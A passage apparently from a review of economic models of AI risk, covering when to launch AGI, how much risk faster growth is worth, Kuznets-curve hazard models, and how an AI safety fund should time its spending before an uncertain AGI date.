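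If the planner can also speed up the arrival of AGI, Bostrom finds that it often should, and that it should then pause before launch, advice he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI is due in five years, a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk, and safety work done before AGI lowers the risk by 5 percent a year. The best plan is to get to AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. If the starting risk is 80 percent, the best plan is to let AGI arrive on schedule and then pause for 2.2 years.

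These rates are Bostrom's guesses, and the advice depends heavily on them. They imply that the first 3.6 months with the finished system achieve as much as seven years of earlier work at 5 percent a year. If researchers need years to understand a finished system, there is much less reason to hurry to build one.

#### Objections

The choice to count only people now alive matters more than anything else in the calculation. It means that the loss from waiting depends on the rate at which individuals die, 2.5 percent a year. Someone who also cares about all the generations that could follow would instead use the yearly risk that humanity ends. If that is 0.1 percent, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest case drops from 19 percent to about 1 percent, and the best wait from a 50 percent starting risk grows from 9 years to about 38. Bostrom says the paper leaves this second calculation for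 later and does not by itself support any particular policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks the disclaimer in Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* is not enough, because policymakers may take the paper as a licence to race. He also objects that most people now alive care about what happens after them, so even a calculation restricted to existing people should count that concern. A LessWrong commenter similarly argues that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that the paper's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom considers only care for others who are already alive, and concludes that it roughly cancels out, since the young care about the old and the old care about the young.

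Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient signs a consent form before surgery, and Häggström would similarly want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched.

People with different life expectancies also prefer different launch dates, which the average doesn't show. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, a person with ten years left to live should accept a launch risk of 48 percent, and a person with sixty years left should accept 13 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first wants to wait four months and the second nearly thirteen years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best wait, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

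A footnote in the paper allows the risk to stand for the share of people who die rather than the chance that everyone does. One reader noticed that the 97 percent cut-off would then also permit killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. The cut-off is based on average life-years, which are the same in both cases, and this is a reason to distrust it even for someone who cares only about people now alive.

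People could also wait longer if ageing became treatable without superintelligence. In Bostrom's scenario where AGI is available today with a 50 percent risk, cutting the death rate to its post-launch level lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, the best pause is almost 15 years.

### Learning about harm by waiting or by using

So far the planner has known the risk at every date. In practice nobody does, and waiting may be worthwhile just to learn more about it. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys models in which a firm isn't sure that a new technology will be profitable. The firm collects evidence and adopts once its confidence passes a threshold. The chance to learn more always gives it a reason to delay, though it also has a reason to hurry if there is an advantage to being first.

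Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to technologies such as generative AI, which raise productivity across many sectors but may be open to dangerous misuse. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best adoption path is gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

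Faster productivity growth can make it better to wait before adopting a risky technology. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 a year, with a 20 percent chance that it also does 20 a year of harm. After one year, everyone learns whether it is harmful, but a sector that has already adopted it can't go back. Over two years, adopting now is worth 12 on average, while waiting a year and adopting only if the technology is harmless is worth 8. Now suppose productivity quadruples in the second year, and the harm with it. Adopting now is worth 30 and waiting is worth 32, because most of the possible benefit and harm now comes in the second year, after people know whether the technology is harmful.

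Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, gives nearly the opposite advice for the case where regulators learn about harms only by seeing AI in real use. They then learn nothing by delaying, so the best policy is generally to speed up adoption and learn about the harms sooner. The case for speeding up is stronger if adoption can be reversed. Economic Policy's summary of the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without releasing the product.

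If the possible harm in the example rises from 20 to 60 a year and users can stop at any time, using the technology for the first year loses 2 on average. Society should wait out that year if it will learn whether the technology is harmful without using it. If it can learn this only through use, it should accept the loss, because it will gain an average of 8 a year from then on. A small trial would be better still, if it reveals as much.

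Acemoglu and Lensman's advice therefore suits harms that research or the passage of time will reveal, while Gans's suits harms that appear only in use and that people can undo. Gans's advice does not suit a fatal catastrophe, because people could not undo it and nobody would be left to learn from it. Releasing weaker systems can still reveal faults in stronger ones, but only faults that both share.

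Tests before release are a third source of information. In Bostrom's version, the planner doesn't know whether the risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between, and each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. Using the test results to decide when to launch works better than fixing any date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait after AGI from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and raises the risk slightly, because the planner no longer delays systems that keep passing. Tests this crude can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and the launch rule needs about that much precision.

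### Who sets the date, and what the wait is for

All of these launch calculations assume a single planner who picks the date. AI developers are closer to Barzel's farmers, since one that waits may find that another has launched first. Bostrom accepts that nobody has full control of the timing. He finds a pause least troublesome when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, but he puts current leads at a few months, which would cover the 3.6-month pause but not the 1.3-year one.

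The models also assume that waiting is enough to make AI safer. Barzel's land gains value because the population grows, whatever the farmers do, but an AI system gets safer only if people work on it. The planner in the first table who expects progress of 10 percent a year waits 17 years. If nobody does any safety work in that time, the risk at launch is still 50 percent and other disasters have had 17 years to happen. The overall chance of success is then 42 percent, compared with 50 percent for launching on the first day.

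Bostrom lists more than a dozen other ways a pause can go wrong. If it comes too early, people may see it as pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Development may move to less careful countries or into military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends, leaving less time to adapt than if there had been no pause.

The months just after AGI is ready may be the most productive for a safety funder, but only if developers pause before releasing it. A funder who expects a pause has the same reasons as in the previous section to hold money in reserve and train people early, and should also arrange access to the laboratories beforehand. A funder who expects immediate release should spend more of the money earlier, on work that doesn't need the finished system.

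## Economic growth when technology can end civilisation

The launch models in the previous section concern when to launch a single system. Growth economists have studied a wider problem, in which a whole society gets richer through new technology that may also destroy it. They ask how much income to give up for safety and how fast technology should advance. Some conclude that faster progress is usually safer in the long run, which matters to anyone who wants to slow AI to gain time for safety research.

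### Why richer people pay more to stay alive

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) asked how growth theory changes when technologies can save or cost lives as well as raise consumption. A conference version of the paper opens with a "Russian roulette" model, in which most new ideas are beneficial but there is a small chance that one is disastrous.

How much danger such a society should accept depends on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ. Each time consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by half if γ is 1 (the log utility of earlier sections) and by three quarters if γ is 2. A year of life does not lose value in this way, so a richer person will give up more dollars to live another year.

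If life is barely worth living at a consumption of 1 and γ is 2, a person who consumes 5 values a year of life at four times their annual consumption, and a person who consumes 10 values it at nine times. With log utility, the multiples are 1.6 and 2.3. People therefore want a larger share of income and research to go into safety as they get richer. In the Russian roulette model with γ above 1, the planner eventually stops developing new technology.

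Health research has grown in the way this theory predicts. According to a summary in NBER (2013), the health-related share of American research rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to more than 25 percent in 2006, and the share of patents for medical equipment and drugs rose from 4 to over 13 percent between 1963 and 1999. But a new drug protects the people who pay for it, while protection against extinction also helps those who don't pay, so a society could spend more on medicine as it grows richer and still neglect the risk of extinction.

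### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). If nothing goes wrong, AGI raises growth to 10 percent a year, but it may also kill everyone. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) called this problem "the Oppenheimer question", after the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

In the simplest version of the model, each year of AI-driven growth raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep the living standard it has reached. At these rates, it should stop once a year of life, initially worth six years' consumption, is worth ten.

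| γ | Years before stopping | Consumption when growth stops, compared with the start | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.2 times | 2% |

A society with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to its welfare. If γ is above 1, welfare cannot rise above a fixed limit. With γ at 2 and the same starting point, even unlimited consumption would raise yearly welfare by only a sixth, so the society should accept at most a 14 percent chance of extinction.

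Longer lives change the answer because their value has no such ceiling. Suppose people discount the future at 1 percent a year, face a 1 percent yearly chance of death, and get nothing from extra consumption. If AI halved their death rate, they should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 25 percent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) describes as surprising the 2024 paper's result that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Bostrom's 97 percent cut-off in the previous section relies on the same effect, with a much larger fall in the death rate.

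*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2026, first version 2025) compares scenarios that range from general abundance to extinction after AI takes over the main decisions. Under what Growiec and Prettner consider realistic risk aversion, a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small extinction risk. If the risk cannot fall to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task. This result reverses only if welfare has no ceiling, and even then the planner would pay a lot for safety.

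The results of these calculations therefore depend mostly on γ, which determines whether welfare has a ceiling. Economists often estimate γ from how people save and invest. Trammell argues in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that such data cannot show how much better off growth makes people, because new goods change what money can buy. Someone with unlimited money in the London of 1500 would probably be worse off than someone with enough money there in 2025. If AI brings goods that nobody can buy today, it could raise welfare by more than is assumed in the table, and the acceptable risk would then be higher.

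### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025) takes the arrival of powerful AI as given and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. Jones starts with a comparison to Covid. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, and many AI experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

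The main argument uses the value that American agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In the model, the best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the extinction risk that remains after the spending, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls if spending rises by 1 percent. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, the right side is 1.8 percent.

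The full calculation allows η to change as spending rises. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone ten years from now, spending could remove at most half of that risk, and one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
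|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| Spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran ten million simulations with the uncertain values drawn at random. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent, and in 65 percent of the simulations society should spend at least 1 percent, or about $850 per American a year. In a third of the simulations it should spend nothing, because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations.

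The weakest part of the model is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar of safety research removes. Jones covers a wide range of values, but the range is a guess, and the model assumes that people can turn 1 percent of GDP into useful safety work immediately. The baseline still leaves room for error, since by Jones's approximation the first dollar spent prevents about three dollars' worth of expected deaths.

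In Jones's model, as in the patent race models in which firms pay as they go, yearly spending is higher but total spending is lower if the risk arrives sooner. The total is about 0.85 years' GDP if the risk arrives in five years and 2 years' GDP if it arrives in twenty. Within the period, though, a dollar does the same good whenever society spends it, so the model determines how much to spend in a decade but not when to spend it.

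### Total risk as an area

Economists studying the speed of growth picture the accumulated hazard H as the area under a graph of the hazard rate against time. The chance of long-run survival is e^(−H), as before, so survival is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep the area finite.

Aschenbrenner used this idea in early versions of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which built on *Life and Growth* and became a working paper in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model under the same title. They start with state risk, the danger of living with a given level of technology, and leave out any government response.

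Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. If technology keeps advancing, it passes through every level once. The time spent in a small step dA is dA divided by the speed of progress, which they write as Ȧ. Adding up the risk level by level instead of year by year gives

H = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Faster technological progress reduces the risk accumulated at each stage because less time is spent there. Suppose technology has to pass through three stages with hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 percent a year, followed by complete safety. At 20 years per stage, the cumulative hazard is 0.08. At 10 years per stage, it is 0.04, and the chance of survival rises from 92 to 96 percent. People alive during the faster passage would see the hazard double after 10 years instead of 20, and might conclude that speed was making them less safe.

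If the hazard never falls towards zero, the area under the hazard curve is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Either way, under these assumptions, faster progress cannot make long-run survival less likely. Stopping progress for good makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard then stays at its current level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare this to returning the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but humanity would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and if it did so often enough, one would end in disaster.

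A temporary boost to technology does not have the same effect as faster progress. If technology jumps to a more dangerous level for a year and then returns to its old path, the world faces an additional year of heightened risk without avoiding any later danger.

### When safety does not speed up with technology

The argument assumes that everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is

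A × (1 + t)^(−2)

In this model, more technology always means more danger. The second factor, (1 + t)^(−2), represents safety tools and policies that improve over time regardless of A. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard is (1 + t)^(k−2). The area under that curve is 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite if k is 1 or more. The table divides all the hazards by ten to make the early years less extreme.

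| k, the speed of technology | Total risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 or more | infinite | 0 |

At k = 1.5 the hazard still falls every year, but too slowly for the total to stay finite.

The effect of faster technological growth on survival depends on whether the safety factor follows technology or the calendar. When k is 0.5, 1 + t equals A², so the same safety factor can also be written as A^(−4), and someone observing only this slower path could not tell the two cases apart. If safety follows technology, raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts the total risk from 0.2 to 0.03 and raises survival from 82 to 97 percent, but the same acceleration makes catastrophe certain if safety follows the calendar.

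Much of the disagreement about slowing AI comes from this difference. Progress on some safety work depends on how far the technology has advanced, as Bostrom expects of work that needs a finished AGI. Training researchers, writing laws and negotiating treaties depend more on how much time has passed. Speeding up science in general might help with both kinds of work, but speeding up AI capability alone is closer to the counterexample.

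### Why risk may rise and then fall

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that richer societies choose more safety. Their planner lets people consume a share x of what technology makes possible and gives up the rest, for example by banning dangerous products or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. A positive α means that technology raises the hazard if nobody acts. They also assume that β is greater than α, so a society can always lower its hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all further gains into safety.

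The planner gives up consumption for safety until the welfare lost by giving up a little more equals the welfare gained from the lower risk. At first people are poor and an extra dollar of consumption matters a great deal, so the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rises. As people get richer, the sacrifice hurts less and there is a better future to protect, so the planner accepts less and less risk and the hazard falls. Economists call this inverted U a Kuznets curve. Some have proposed that pollution follows the same shape, rising as poor countries industrialise and falling once people are rich enough to pay for clean air. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner argues that faster growth brings forward the date when society shifts resources to safety, and so reduces the total risk over time, which is the area under the curve.

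The hazard falls fast enough to give civilisation a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. With log utility (γ = 1) it falls in proportion to 1/t, so the total hazard over time is infinite, and with γ below 1 it levels off above zero. The log-utility society that accepted a one-in-three risk for faster growth would therefore have no chance of surviving indefinitely in this model either.

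In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, technology grows at 2 percent a year, and the starting year is 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at just under 0.2 percent around 2049, and eventually declines by 0.4 percent a year. It adds up to 0.43 over all future years, which gives about a 65 percent chance of survival. More than nine tenths of that total comes after the peak, because the hazard declines so slowly.

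If technology jumped forward ten years today, the world would skip the risk of the next ten years, and its chance of survival would rise by 0.7 percentage points. A safety advance that lowered every future hazard by 2.6 percent would raise it by the same amount. Planned growth also improves the chance of survival before it arrives, because a planner who expects a better future has more to protect and takes more care now.

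Slow growth can end civilisation in this model even if growth never stops. With the simulation's parameter values, civilisation can survive only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time.

### Danger from the advance itself

Jones's models, like Bostrom's image of drawing balls from an urn, concern transition risk, the risk that comes with each new discovery. If each discovery carries a fixed risk, slowing down doesn't change the total risk of making a given number of discoveries, but stopping earlier reduces it.

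Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level of technology and multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so the total risk changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total by 29 percent. If ζ is 1.5, it raises the total by 41 percent. ζ could exceed 1 if many simultaneous experiments overwhelm the people who check them.

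Acceleration is safer when the planner responds well to it. With the simulation's values for γ and β, a brief acceleration after safety spending has begun lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 5, because the planner reacts to the higher hazard by spending more, and the same spending covers all the experiments running at once. Wastewater monitoring for new diseases works this way, but safety equipment in each laboratory does not, because twice as many laboratories need twice as much of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this advantage.

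Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine the two kinds of risk in the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth can increase both consumption and safety.

A small example shows why the safest growth rate is positive but can still be lower than the current rate. Suppose state risk is 0.1 percent a year, and transition risk is also 0.1 percent a year at 2 percent growth but rises with the square of the growth rate. At 2 percent growth, technology doubles every 35 years, and each doubling adds 0.069 to the total risk. At 1 percent growth, a doubling adds 0.087, because the world is exposed to state risk for longer. At 4 percent it also adds 0.087, because each doubling carries more transition risk. The safest rate is 2 percent. If transition risk were four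 times as large, the safest rate would be 1 percent, and an economy growing at 2 percent would be safer if it slowed down.

The revised paper's safest rate is positive, so permanent stagnation is not the safest course, but the current rate could still be too high, particularly for a single technology such as AI. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, therefore goes further than the result when it takes the paper to mean that caution belongs in "steering and reinforcement, not in braking".

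### Would anyone respond like the planner?

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high estimates of existential risk make efforts to reduce it less valuable unless the danger will soon pass. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument that the danger will pass. But in the 2020 version of the model, consumption drives the risk, while Thorstad thinks technology drives the most worrying risks. Without the link to consumption, the model gives little reason to expect richer people to reduce them.

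Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their new model withstands this criticism. They are partly right, since technology now raises the hazard directly, but the optimistic result still requires β to be greater than α. If technology becomes dangerous faster than restraint can offset it, holding consumption steady no longer lowers the hazard, and catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. Aschenbrenner likewise warned in an early draft that averting catastrophe might be impossible. Nobody has data that would show which case applies to advanced AI.

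Carl Shulman raised a different objection in a 2019 forum discussion of a draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and that this fear does not fade as they get richer. If rivalry drives the risk, growth might never produce the turn towards safety. One commenter called the paper a simple model that was useful to work through but should not change anyone's beliefs very much.

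Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on good policy, and cite Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that actual policy falls far short. They answer that slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefit of getting rich sooner. Whether the failure persists matters more here than its size. With the simulation's values, a government that gave the future only a tenth of its full weight would eventually face a hazard about six times the planner's, but the hazard would still fall and survival would still be possible. If a government let competition override safety at every income level, the hazard would never start to fall.

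In the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh gives reasons to expect a lasting failure to invest enough in protection. Each country hopes that others will pay for it, and future people cannot vote or pay. Companies profit from more powerful technology, while much of the benefit of defensive work goes to their rivals. Growth removes none of these causes. Jones also thinks that AI laboratories impose very large costs on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

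In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth lowers risk largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. They do not present their work as a case for leaving AI unregulated, and they favour targeted safety measures that do little to slow general progress.

### What carries over to scheduling safety work

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner spends nothing on safety until around 2049 and then spends a growing share of income. The initial period of zero spending comes from a detail of the hazard formula, and they show that a small change to it makes some early spending worthwhile. The tendency to spend more later has a more basic cause, which is that safety spending in the model lowers the hazard only in the year it occurs. Research, however, produces knowledge that lasts. In Gan's takeoff model, a laboratory spends on safety early because that knowledge provides protection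 in every later month.

The model's time horizon is also too long for AI. A commenter in the forum thread asked why the early draft's graphs cover hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk cover 20 to 100. The arrival dates for transformative AI that Growiec and Prettner collected in April 2026 run from 2027 to 2047, all before the simulated planner begins to act. Rising wealth would change people's priorities little in that time, so a safety funder cannot count on it to bring in much new money before AGI. After ten years of 2 percent growth, people would be 22 percent richer, and with γ at 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 16 percent more relative to consumption.

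How risk is spread over time matters more to a funder than its average level. In the simulation, postponing a lasting safety advance by ten years loses 2.6 percent of its benefit, because most of the danger lies in later centuries. If the same total risk fell entirely within the next ten years, the delay would lose the whole benefit. Aschenbrenner's argument for hurrying through a dangerous period and the case for early safety research can both be right, but for different hazard curves.

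A funder deciding whether to support a slowdown of AI can start by listing the safety work it would help. A two-year delay gives researchers two more years to train students, test monitoring systems and agree on standards, if they have the money. It helps much less with work that needs the next generation of AI systems, because those systems would also arrive two years later. Every other danger that AI might have reduced also lasts two years longer. At the simulation's hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the delay would add about 0.2 percentage points to the total risk, even if AI could have removed all of those dangers. The slowdown would then be worthwhile if the extra safety work lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that.

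## A charitable fund spending before an unknown AGI date

A charity that funds AI safety work has a limited pot of money and perhaps only a few years to use it, whereas the planner in a growth model decides for a whole society over centuries. In 2014, researchers began to work out how such a charity should time its work.

### Early work and late work

Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked which work against human extinction and similar disasters is most valuable to do early. The main reason to delay is what Ord calls nearsightedness. Research done decades ahead may address the wrong danger, or a problem that someone else would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

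Other work benefits from an early start. Correcting a mistaken strategy helps more the sooner it happens, and early training is useful for longer. Recruitment can increase the labour available later, perhaps by a hundred hours for each hour spent early. Some research has to be done in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for lost time. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI by 2040, and therefore recommended strategy, training and recruitment for the next decade and more specific research after that.

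Cotton-Barratt, who put more weight on early AGI, also suspected that researchers avoid the early case because they dislike looking foolish. If early AGI has a 1 percent chance, work on it will look wasted 99 times out of 100. The early case meant AGI by 2035, so a fund that now expects AGI around 2030 is expecting the case that Cotton-Barratt's colleagues mostly thought unlikely.

Some donors, including Dickens in 2020, argued for patience with money too, because invested money grows and buys more work later. In a simple model of this choice, safety donors decide together once a decade how much to spend. Nobody in the model knows how much research is enough, and if donors have paid for too little when AGI arrives, everyone dies. Otherwise, they spend the remaining money on other good things. If the median AGI date is 30 years away, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 percent of capital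 a year. With a median of ten years, it is 5 percent a year for the first decade, and with a median of a century, the donors spend nothing for 50 years. In an earlier version, leftover money had no value after AGI, and the donors spent a much larger share each decade, as the leftover-value rule for oil would suggest.

### How Cook and Corlouer's model works

In the model that Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022, a single fund holds money M and spends x_R a year on research and x_I on influence over AI developers. Research adds to a stock R, which includes technical knowledge and skilled people. Influence adds to a stock I, which includes personal connections and laws. With Cook's guesses for the main numbers, the three stocks change each year by

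M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The interest rate r starts at 20 percent, because the wealth of the movement's donors had been growing that fast, and falls towards 8.5 percent. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 23 percent more research. Research loses 3 percent of its value a year, and influence loses 25 percent because a developer that listens to the fund today may not be the one that builds AGI. The factor c(t) represents competition for influence. A dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and Cook guessed that it would eventually buy 2 percent as much.

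The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, in which one can partly replace the other. If AGI arrives at date t, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance and l sets how steeply the chance rises. This curve is S-shaped, so extra preparedness helps most in the middle and little near either end. The fund maximises

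∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the forecaster's probability for each AGI date. It follows a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates. The discount rate d is 2 percent a year, to allow for other disasters that would make the work useless.

To find the best path, Cook and Corlouer use optimal control. They give each stock a value at each date, which is how much one more unit would add to the final result. On the best path, the next dollar must add the same amount whether the fund saves it or spends it on research or influence. For research, this means

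v_R × 0.3 × x_R^(−0.7) = v_M

where v_R and v_M are the values of a unit of research and a dollar. If research loses half its value relative to money, the fund should cut research spending by about 63 percent. The value of research falls as likely AGI dates pass, because there are fewer dates left on which it could help. The starting stocks are known, and at the end of the plan the fund must have no money left and no use for more research or influence. A computer program searches for a path that fits both ends, though it does not always find the best one.

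Much of this comes from older economic models. AGI corresponds to Kamien and Schwartz's outside rival, whose date the firm cannot change. Money that the fund can spend or save replaces oil, and knowledge builds up and decays as in Doraszelski's race. No earlier model has a stock of influence, which loses value quickly and costs more every year. The S-shaped curve is also new, and it replaces a prize that the firm either wins or loses. The curve can give the fund increasing returns at first, so a poorly prepared fund may do best to save until it can afford a big improvement.

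### The 2022 results

Cook and Corlouer estimated that safety funders were spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year. They recommended at least 5 percent, and up to 35 percent in some cases. The table gives the approximate best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030. Its three difficulty levels correspond to a 25, 10 and 4 percent chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Median AGI date | Easy problem | Medium problem | Hard problem |
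|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is near and to save more if it is far off. A fund with decades ahead can wait until its money has grown enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but a fund that expects AGI by 2030 doesn't have time to wait.

The best schedule usually raised the modeled chance of success by 5 to 15 percent compared with spending only the interest. These are relative gains, so a 30 percent chance would rise to between 31.5 and 34.5 percent. Compared with spending 4 percent of capital every year, the gain was 39 percent for a problem of medium difficulty with a median AGI date of 2030, and under 2 percent for a hard problem with a median date of 2050.

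The leftover-value rule would have given a much lower rate for the 2030 median. An even chance of AGI within eight years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 9 percent a year. With a 2 percent discount rate, and if leftover money is worthless, the fund should spend 11 percent a year. The S-shaped curve probably explains much of the difference. Once a fund is well prepared, further spending adds little, so it has less reason to save money for later years.

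The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent only about five minutes on some of them. Cook later drew nearly all of them at random from plausible ranges, to find plans that do well in many possible worlds. The best fixed spending rate was then 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best plan with one rate change was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These rates are above what funders were spending but far below the 35 percent in the table, so the case for very fast spending depends on being fairly sure that AGI is near.

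#### A warning before AGI

Cook and Corlouer also added a "fire alarm", a last period in which the fund knows that AGI is coming and can spend some of its savings. The fund's discounted chance of success rose by 36 percent if it could spend a tenth of its money over six months, and by 56 percent if it could spend a fifth over a year. In this model the alarm made it best to spend faster beforehand, although under the leftover-value rule a useful last period is a reason to hold money back.

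This is probably because Cook assumed money would buy little research during the alarm. Doubling the money spent during the alarm produces only about 3.5 percent more research, while doubling the research done beforehand produces 23 percent more. The alarm therefore makes earlier research more valuable, but not money.

One reader pointed out a mathematical flaw in the alarm results. The model represents poor returns during the alarm by raising spending to a small power, but this lowers the result only if spending is more than one unit. Half a million dollars would therefore buy more research during the alarm than before it if the unit is a million dollars, and less if the unit is a dollar. The flaw doesn't affect the main results, which leave out the alarm.

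#### Heavy spending after the most likely date

In a second model, the fund has a stock of people, skills and trust that grows by 40 percent a year at first and later by 20 percent. The fund can use up this stock on direct work, which Cook and Corlouer call crunching. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses at most about 3 percent of the stock a year at first, and with a median of 2030, it uses 5 to 10 percent. In every case, the heaviest crunching begins after the single most likely AGI date. One commenter found this so counterintuitive that they wondered if it was a reason to reject the model.

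Waiting until the most likely AGI date can be reasonable, because on a lopsided probability curve that date comes long before the median. With even odds of AGI by 2040 and a 75 percent chance by 2060, seen from 2022, the most likely year is about 2027, and the chance that AGI has arrived by then is only 13 percent. Cook and Corlouer argue for waiting because the stock of resources grows faster than the probability of AGI falls. The growth is the weaker assumption. A movement gains a great deal by waiting if it grows by 20 percent a year for decades, but few movements sustain that growth.

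The money behind safety work did not grow so steadily. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth behind effective altruism, the charitable movement that funds much of this work. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held $17 billion of it. FTX collapsed in November 2022, weeks after they published. In their model, halving the fund's starting money cuts the discounted chance of success from 32 to 22 percent.

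### Current forecasts as hazard rates

When Cook and Corlouer wrote, the median AGI date on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2040. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the research.

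If a forecast gives probability P that AGI arrives within T years, the implied constant hazard is −ln(1 − P)/T. The update was published 1.14 years before the end of 2027, so the 35 percent chance implies a hazard of 38 percent a year and the 65 percent chance implies 92 percent.

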